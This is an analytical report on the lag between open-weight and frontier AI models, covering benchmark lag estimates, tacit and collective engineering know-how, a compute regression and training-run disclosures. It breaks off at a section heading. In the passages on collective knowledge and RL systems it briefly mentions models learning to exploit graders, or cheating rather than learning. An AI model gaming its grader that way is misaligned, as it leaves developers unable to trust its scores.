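# Talent concentration and tacit engineering knowledge at frontier AI labs

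## The lag, and the kinds of knowledge that might explain it

Frontier labs are the AI companies whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models and keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on their own servers. Other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, publish weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it.

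One explanation for the lag is that people inside frontier labs know things outsiders don't, because they have run very large training jobs, chosen the data for them and made reinforcement learning work. The labs choose not to publish some of this knowledge, and some of it is hard to write down. The lag may also have causes other than knowledge, such as frontier labs having far more chips.

Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the know-how used to produce them. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to replicate a model. Few strong models are open source in this sense. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. So developers of both open-weight and closed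 models have secrets, and Moonshot may well know things that OpenAI does not.

### How large the lag is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. Its method note gives 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied a lot over that period. It disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, and returned when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

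Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted the days back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch tests this by refitting its index many times on resampled benchmark scores. The standard is generous, because an open-weight model counts as level if it scores higher in just 5% of the refits.

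The average lag is six months if a model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Whether the two-point gap with Gemini matters depends on the standard. The rise in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because Epoch changed its method between the two measurements and the interval around the earlier estimate easily includes four.

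*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule. It counted an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the first closed model to match its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same rule. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

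The order of those two models does not quite fit the idea that know-how spreads by personal contact. Amazon recruits in the same labour market as OpenAI and Anthropic, while Moonshot is in Beijing. If contact were all that mattered, Ergo should have been the closer of the two. This is only one comparison, though, and the two companies differ in many other ways.

Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The most important comparison is probably in *How far behind are open models*, which analyzes 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model crosses each threshold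 to when an open-weight model does. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

The likely reason is that some developers of open-weight models train on material close to the public tests. The private figure is also imperfect, because testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which can degrade them slightly, and some of the "private" questions had been exposed to closed labs. Still, a score that comes from practising for the test is weak evidence that a developer knows how to build a strong model, so the longer lag deserves more weight here than the headline figure of three or four months.

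Analyses disagree about whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, conclude that it is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. It took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the era of agents, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of date from which to measure the lag. Cloutier and colleagues also chose their benchmarks partly by taste, and they report that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their composite.

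A lag in months can be roughly converted into a multiple of compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Together these give a fifteenfold advance a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months (15 to the power of one third). If know-how alone explained a four-month lag, frontier labs would have to get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as their followers do. For a nine-month lag, they would have to get about 7.6 times as much. Both multiples are only rough guides, because the threefold estimate comes from models from 2012 to 2023.

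The lag in know-how is longer than the lag in products for two reasons. First, labs know how to build a model before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Second, followers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and so copy an ability without learning how the leader produced it.

### Where experience enters

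A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Before pretraining, the team has to choose a data mixture, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources. The stage after pretraining now relies heavily on reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

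Textbooks cover the methods for training large models, but a full-size run costs too much for a team to try ten versions and keep the best. Teams instead run ablations, which are small experiments that change or remove one ingredient, and bet that the results will hold in a run hundreds of times larger. But some improvements disappear at scale, and others appear only at scale. If the loss jumps weeks into a run, someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint or stop.

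AI labs' spending suggests that much of their work is finding things out. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most compute at AI labs goes to experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read everything the frontier labs have published.

### Four kinds of know-how

Arguments about what frontier labs know tend to run four things together. They behave very differently when an employee leaves.

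A secret is know-how that its holders withhold, though they could write it down and an outsider could understand it. Some secrets fit in one sentence. A lab might find, for instance, that changing one constant in its loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, keeps its largest runs from failing. This might take months of experiments to discover, but someone could pass it on in seconds, and a rival with a similar set-up could use it the same afternoon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, they say the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

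Embodied knowledge sits in code, configuration files and machines. A newcomer can run a mature training system without knowing why many of its settings have the values they do. The system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorize. An engineer who changes employers and obeys the law has to rebuild it without the original code, presumably faster than the first time.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders cannot fully put into words and that passes mainly through practice and personal contact. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, people can recognise one face among thousands but cannot say how. Reading a loss curve, the plot of a training run's loss over time, is a skill of this sort. An experienced engineer can see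 that one bump is harmless and that another means trouble in a few days. Engineers write some of this down as rules of thumb, but someone still has to judge whether a rule fits a particular curve.

The classic evidence that such knowledge can delay competent people comes from physics laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) followed scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It was small, the equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make the simple version in a few days. Collins interviewed members of the seven British laboratories he found working on it in 1971, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources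 alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a successful one, telephoned it or hired someone who had worked there.

The written accounts fell short for several reasons, and only some of them involve tacit knowledge. Some authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered their visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Often, though, the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the second laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American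 group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later sorted what a visit can convey into five kinds: what the expert conceals (a secret in the sense above), what the expert does not think to mention, what has to be pointed at or felt, what the expert does without noticing, and abilities, such as speaking a language, that people use without knowing how they do it.

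His case was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported extremely long ringing times that no Western laboratory could match. Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still failed there until he returned in June 1999. A member of the Glasgow team then took the skill to Stanford and repeated the measurement with no Russian present.

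Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons design in a 1995 article. The physics was widely known and the design laboratories had detailed computer models, but designers still relied on judgement about how far to trust those models. They acquired that judgement through tests and years of work beside older designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, the skill could die out with its holders, and nuclear weapons would become to some degree "uninvented". In their account, the need for tacit knowledge delayed the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China by years, because each had to do much of the work for itself, but all four succeeded.

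AI may depend on tacit knowledge less than lasers or bombs do. Software can be copied exactly, and a configuration file records settings that no laser builder would have thought to write down. Collins also describes how tacit skills become routine when people come to understand what they were doing and put it into words, or when somebody packages the procedure so that others can run it without the skill. AI engineers do this all the time when they turn a colleague's judgement into an automatic check. But a laboratory could afford to fail with a £2,000 laser and try again, whereas very few organisations get to practise on frontier-scale training runs.

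Collective knowledge is spread across a team, so no member has all of it. One group knows which graders the model has learned to exploit, another how to keep thousands of chips synchronized, and another which tasks are still hard enough for the model to learn from. Each group relies on the others being right. Collins's similar term, "collective tacit knowledge," refers to knowledge located in society as a whole, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of Collins's 2010 book. A lab's RL team is much smaller than a society, and a rival could in principle hire all of it.

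A working RL system is the hardest of the three examples to classify because it combines several kinds of knowledge. Most of it is embodied in the code that generates attempts, grades them and updates the model. Keeping it working takes collective knowledge. It also contains many secrets that can each be stated in a sentence, and someone needs tacit judgement to tell whether a rising score means the model is learning or cheating. A rival with a copy of the code would have most of the system but might still struggle to run it. The other two examples are easier to classify, since the changed constant is a secret and reading the loss curve takes tacit judgement.

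RAND's report uses a single term for all of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar features. They leave out model weights, raw datasets and what is already public. An insight has four properties that affect how easily it escapes:

- its size, from a few lines of pseudocode to a whole training pipeline;
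- access, meaning how many staff need it to do their jobs;
- its medium, which may be documents, code, weights or someone's head;
- its observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the product.

Two more properties affect how much a piece of knowledge is worth to a rival: transferability to other models and hardware, and shelf life, the time before someone supersedes it or finds it independently. RAND needs only one broad category because it uses the term to work out what five levels of security would require. Medium and observability matter most for explaining the lag. Everyone could see the idea of a reasoning model once OpenAI released o1, and several other labs had their own within months, but a trick for stabilising a training run can leave no trace in the product.

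### The hypothesis and what it predicts

A falsifiable version of the know-how hypothesis is that a developer of open-weight models would still trail a frontier lab by months if it had the same compute and purchased data but could not train on the lab's outputs. The lag would remain because the lab's staff have know-how about large training runs, data mixtures and RL that outsiders cannot get from published work. A stronger version adds that most of this know-how is tacit or collective, so it transfers only when people move.

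The lag on public benchmarks averages four months, which leaves a follower little time to work out what the leader did. *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a follower who fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train one, which might take three months. Only the stricter measurements, which put the lag at six to ten months, leave much time beyond that. A follower can also start before the release if it learns about the model early through gossip or a new recruit. Economists use the term "spillover" for know-how that reaches a rival without payment, whether through talk, hiring, papers or reverse engineering.

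If the hypothesis is right, there should be evidence of it when labs hire, when they publish, and when outsiders try to work without the labs' help.

- Hiring experienced people from a frontier lab should improve the new employer's models by more than their number and the available compute would suggest. If the know-how is a secret, one recruit is enough and the gain comes at once. Embodied knowledge would delay the gain until the recruits had rebuilt their tools. With tacit judgement, a few individuals should make a lasting difference, and with collective knowledge only groups that move together should. The lab they leave should suffer too, but only if it loses tacit or collective knowledge, since it keeps its secrets and its code.
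- A complete published recipe, with data and code, should let others catch up quickly if secrets and embodied knowledge make up most of the difference. If tacit knowledge does, people who follow the recipe should get stuck, as the laser builders did. By the same reasoning, a frontier lab that stops publishing should lengthen the lag only if its papers contained what others needed.
- Teams with no veterans of frontier labs should do clearly worse than teams with the same compute that have some. A team that reaches the frontier without such contact is evidence against the stronger version, though not against secrets, because it may have found the same ones independently. In Collins's study a British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the second version of the laser.

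The hypothesis also implies that some developers should consistently outperform others at equal compute. A regression across several hundred models can test this.

The same lag could have four other explanations. The first is a difference in compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which is a larger difference than is needed to explain the lag. The second is distillation, which could explain why followers stay so close without knowing much, though Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed little to that model. The third is purchased data, since a richer lab can pay experts to write tasks and solutions that a poorer one has to do without. The fourth is selection, because a developer that reaches the frontier has a commercial reason to stop releasing its weights,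 and its best model then counts as closed.

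## A regression on 809 models: how much performance is specific to the developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to test whether some developers consistently outperform others at equal compute. The MIT researchers use "secret sauce" for anything that lets one company systematically get more out of its compute than others do, such as fine-tuning methods, good datasets, stronger models to learn from or sound engineering. The term covers more than know-how, because a company can buy a dataset, and it can train on another model's outputs without understanding how that model was built.

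They found a lot of secret sauce, but mainly in small models. At the frontier they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute.

### The data and the equation

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. Most are from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on open-weight models until March 2025. The researchers added closed models and some large open-weight ones from a leaderboard kept by the benchmark's creators. They calculated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens.

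The sample is less varied than its size suggests. 770 of the leaderboard's entries come from only 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version is listed with its base model's token count. The study therefore treats a hobbyist who fine-tuned Meta's Llama as having produced the resulting score with Llama's compute. It also uses small developers as the baseline for comparing all the others, and their scores probably depend partly on large companies' know-how. If so, the large companies' advantages are bigger than they appear.

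The regression is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score, and the left side is its log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. Log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, whereas raw scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, relative to models released before October 2023. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the model effect is whatever remains.

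The coefficient β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. Any other effect can be converted into a compute factor M, the multiple of compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Since β × log₁₀(M) must equal the effect, M = 10^(effect / β).

For models released from July 2024 on, the period effect is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. A developer using early-2023 methods would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a late-2024 model. DeepSeek's developer effect is 0.282, which gives a factor of 2.3 by the same steps.

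### The developer factors

The table converts the effects that Mertens and colleagues report for ten developers. The intervals are rough calculations from the standard errors, and they are probably too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in β.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds (standard error) | Compute factor | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 | 41 to 92 |
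| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8.2 |

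The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to be of much use. OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. This is probably because these labs train with so much more compute than everyone else that the regression can hardly separate the effect of the lab from the effect of the compute. For a model with 3,000 times the compute of a typical one, changing β by one standard error (0.192) shifts the developer's estimated effect by about 0.67, which is almost as large as the standard error for OpenAI.

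The estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft are precise, but their high factors are probably weak evidence of skill. Microsoft's best-known small models of the period, the Phi series, were trained largely on synthetic text written by larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% in the data, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The data list Minitron's training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, roughly 300 times as much by the same formula. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a general problem with such estimates, since distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency whenever the teacher's compute isn't counted. In its example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of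 the training compute, an apparent gain of about thirtyfold.

DeepSeek's factor is probably too low, because the data seem to overstate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The data put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if N is all 671 billion. That is about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

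This error affects the comparison most relevant to the know-how hypothesis. The researchers also ran the regression on just the 61 largest models from major developers, and those coefficients imply that OpenAI gets about four times as much out of each unit of compute as DeepSeek does. Correcting the sixteenfold overcount could easily reverse that order, and the figure for OpenAI's compute is itself a guess.

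Models from the same developer also differ a lot. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, while the most efficient of the ten companies is only about 27 times as efficient as the least. This fits badly with the idea that a company applies one stock of know-how to everything it builds. On a mathematics benchmark the spread between models is 186-fold, so some of it must come from what a developer was aiming for with a particular model. Errors in measured compute, like the one for DeepSeek-V3, also widen the spread.

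Some of the leftover variation may still reflect know-how, because the regression gives each developer a single effect for 2022 to 2025. If a lab discovers something in early 2024 and its rivals have it by the autumn, the advantage barely changes the lab's average and shows up mostly in the model effects. A short-lived advantage like this could still produce a lag of a few months.

### Compute at the frontier

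The figure of 80–90% comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

These percentages depend on an arbitrary baseline. Calculating the share of a score that comes from compute requires choosing an amount to treat as no compute, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP. With a baseline of 10^22 FLOP, the shares would be about 52% and 81%.

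The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the move from Meta to OpenAI +0.3, and model effects −1.3. So compute accounts for more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, and the 10^27.6 FLOP in the data is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true number were ten times lower, compute would contribute +2.1 and the unexplained shortfall would shrink to −0.5. Compute would still be the main cause by a wide margin. The researchers also reran the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates, which left 793 models, and compute still dominated. This supports their general claim about compute, but it is weak evidence about secret sauce at OpenAI, because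 the models it drops are the large closed ones.

I think the finding correctly explains why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, when training compute had grown about 5,000-fold. It explains much less about why one lab trails another in the same month. If a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in compute, it amounts to a difference of 0.31 in log-odds, or about five percentage points for a model scoring 80%. The gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer is four times as large, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have a know-how advantage big enough to explain the whole lag without it showing up in this regression.

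### Reasoning models and the use of large compute

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not capture the compute such models use while answering. Including these models somewhat lowers the estimated contribution of compute to progress at the frontier, though compute remains the largest factor. The data also stop in March 2025, just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training.

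The omission is serious for this question. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

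Labs seem to have got this gain at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still active in 2026, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both labs got the same speed-up from large-scale RL, with Anthropic about a year later. Yet Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Both could be true if the basic method is a secret that outsiders can work out quickly, but getting steady gains from it at scale takes experience. The timing could also reflect how much compute each lab gave to RL, so it is only a hint that experience matters.

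Pretraining offers a similar hint that skill limits how much compute a lab can use. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. A forum commentator, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up using compute and research that had built up in the meantime.

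If that account is right, OpenAI had the chips for a larger run well before it could make one work. A regression would attribute the eventual improvement to compute, although OpenAI had lacked know-how. The account rests on public remarks and guesses about which model is which, so it deserves only modest weight. But it shows why "80–90% compute" need not mean that a rival with the same chips would get the same result.

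### Whether better methods gain more at larger scale

The MIT regression assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss.

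Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the combined saving over an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer, was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at an easy loss target and 29 times less at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023-sized training runs gives a 352-fold advantage. Another 3.7-fold gain came from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which was to train on more data for a given model size. The other improvements counted gave a further 2.6-fold gain, and all of these multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the total gain.

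Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The total has also changed considerably between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose conference listing gave 6,930-fold. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule. If the gains from public ideas like these grow with scale, a lab with more compute gets more from them, and an outsider could mistake that for superior know-how.

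Scale also affects who can learn what works. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A list of the ideas that still work at large scale would be a simple secret, short enough to fit on a page, but compiling it takes a lot of compute. The compute and know-how explanations therefore partly overlap.

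Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, which may matter more than anything they did test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their runs were small too, at up to 10^19 FLOP. Still, if data are the larger source of progress, much of the useful know-how is about data, which even developers of open-weight models rarely publish.

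### Three ways to make up for less compute

A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute might keep up by using it better. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways to do this and asks whether each helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the rival. A technique that makes both labs twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

Ho expects richer labs to innovate faster, if anything. Experiments take compute, and he points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty, developed the transformer, modern scaling laws and reasoning models. A poorer lab could still invent better methods, since scarcity gives it a reason to try risky ideas, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones.

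It could also copy, through gossip, hiring or reconstruction from public information. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the outline of the design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and Ho estimates that it used roughly half the training compute.

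Ho doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap, partly because frontier labs also benefit from spillovers. They read the papers of open-weight developers and hire from them and from universities. He also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2–3%, but this is weak evidence about training efficiency.

The point about two-way spillovers is stronger for some channels than for others. Published papers may well help the frontier labs more, because DeepSeek publishes a lot and OpenAI publishes little. Leaks and departing staff should help the follower more, since the leader has more worth taking. Ho's argument shows that spillovers need not close the gap, but it doesn't establish how large the net flow is.

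Finally, the poorer lab could train on the outputs of the richer lab's models. Ho thinks this is the most promising of the three options and guesses that it could improve efficiency several-fold. The leader can't benefit in the same way from a weaker model. However, the gains vary suspiciously between benchmarks, and Ho expects followers to need their own large-scale RL anyway. He concludes that followers can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but probably can't close it.

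### What a compute gap is worth in months

Suppose effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods and data) grows G-fold a year at both the leader and the follower. If the follower is L months behind, the leader has G^(L/12) times as much effective compute. Conversely, if that ratio is R, the follower is 12 × log(R) / log(G) months behind.

In RAND's figures, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined growth of fifteenfold. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute should produce a lag of about ten months if the two labs are otherwise equal. The four-month lag on public benchmarks implies a gap of only 2.5-fold.

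Both growth rates are assumptions, and newer estimates of efficiency growth are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table keeps compute growth at fivefold throughout.

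| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold compute gap | Gap implied by a four-month lag | Gap implied by a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 10.2 months | 2.5× | 7.6× |
| 10× | 50× | 7.1 months | 3.7× | 19× |
| 16× | 80× | 6.3 months | 4.3× | 27× |
| 60× | 300× | 4.8 months | 6.7× | 72× |

In the first row, followers do better than their compute predicts, by a factor of about four. Distillation alone could explain that difference if Ho is right in guessing that its effect is several-fold. The gap between final training runs may also be smaller than the gap between total budgets, because frontier labs spend heavily on experiments and on serving customers. Practising for public benchmarks probably explains some of the difference too. On private benchmarks, where the lag is about nine months, there is little left to explain.

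The higher rates should be used with some care. MIRI's rate is based on the most compute-efficient models at each date, and some of those may be efficient because they were trained on a larger model's outputs. Using this rate as the background rate of progress can therefore hide the help that followers get from leaders.

The frontier labs could still have a know-how advantage that is masked by the help followers get from distillation and spillovers. With a tenfold compute gap and an effective gap of 2.5-fold, the leaders' know-how advantage equals the followers' gain from this help divided by four. The leaders have no advantage if the help is worth a factor of four, but get 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute if it is worth a factor of ten. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the true lag is nine months, the leaders would be almost twice as efficient even if followers had no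 help.

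## Large training runs: what DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have disclosed

Most of the evidence about what a team has to know to carry out a large pretraining run comes from developers of open-weight models, who have described their training in detail and sometimes admitted what went wrong. Measures of efficiency don't show this knowledge, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their runs. The open-weight developers' reports contain remedies for most of the common faults, and other experienced teams have copied several of these remedies. But the reports mostly leave out failed experiments, and a team can't learn about bugs in its own software from them.

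### Hardware failures

In 2022 Meta published the language model OPT-175B and the logbook its engineers kept while training it on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up and stayed up, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) and tried again. They also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through, saw progress stall and switched back.

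By 2024 Meta had automated most of this work. Its report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours, and attributes about 78% of them to hardware. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. At the same failure rate per chip, a 2,048-chip cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 would stop about once a day.

The remedy for machine failures is to save checkpoints often, detect the broken machine, swap in another and resume. Anyone can copy this from a paper, and public courses now teach the details. For example, slides from Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) explain how to distribute files across a cluster quickly by having each machine pass on its copy as soon as it receives it.

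Some failures depend on the particular cluster. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100s. Training speed collapsed within hours of launch. The 24-terabyte dataset was on a shared storage system that other teams were also filling, and the system had begun moving parts of it to slower storage. The engineers copied the whole dataset onto every machine. Copying it to a replacement machine then took an hour and a half, so they kept a spare with the data already loaded.

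### Four models from two companies

The most informative engineering documents come from DeepSeek, which published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot, which published *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot introduced its next model in a launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). It later released the weights, a technical report and some of the software it had used, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

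All four are mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The table leaves out the shared experts that process every token.

| Model | Published | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Experts used per token | Optimizer | Instability reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | AdamW | None that needed a rollback |
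| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 8 of 384 | MuonClip | No loss spikes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | Mostly Muon | Recurring loss spikes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | Per-Head Muon | Spikes in tests of one image encoder |

### Numerical error at low precision

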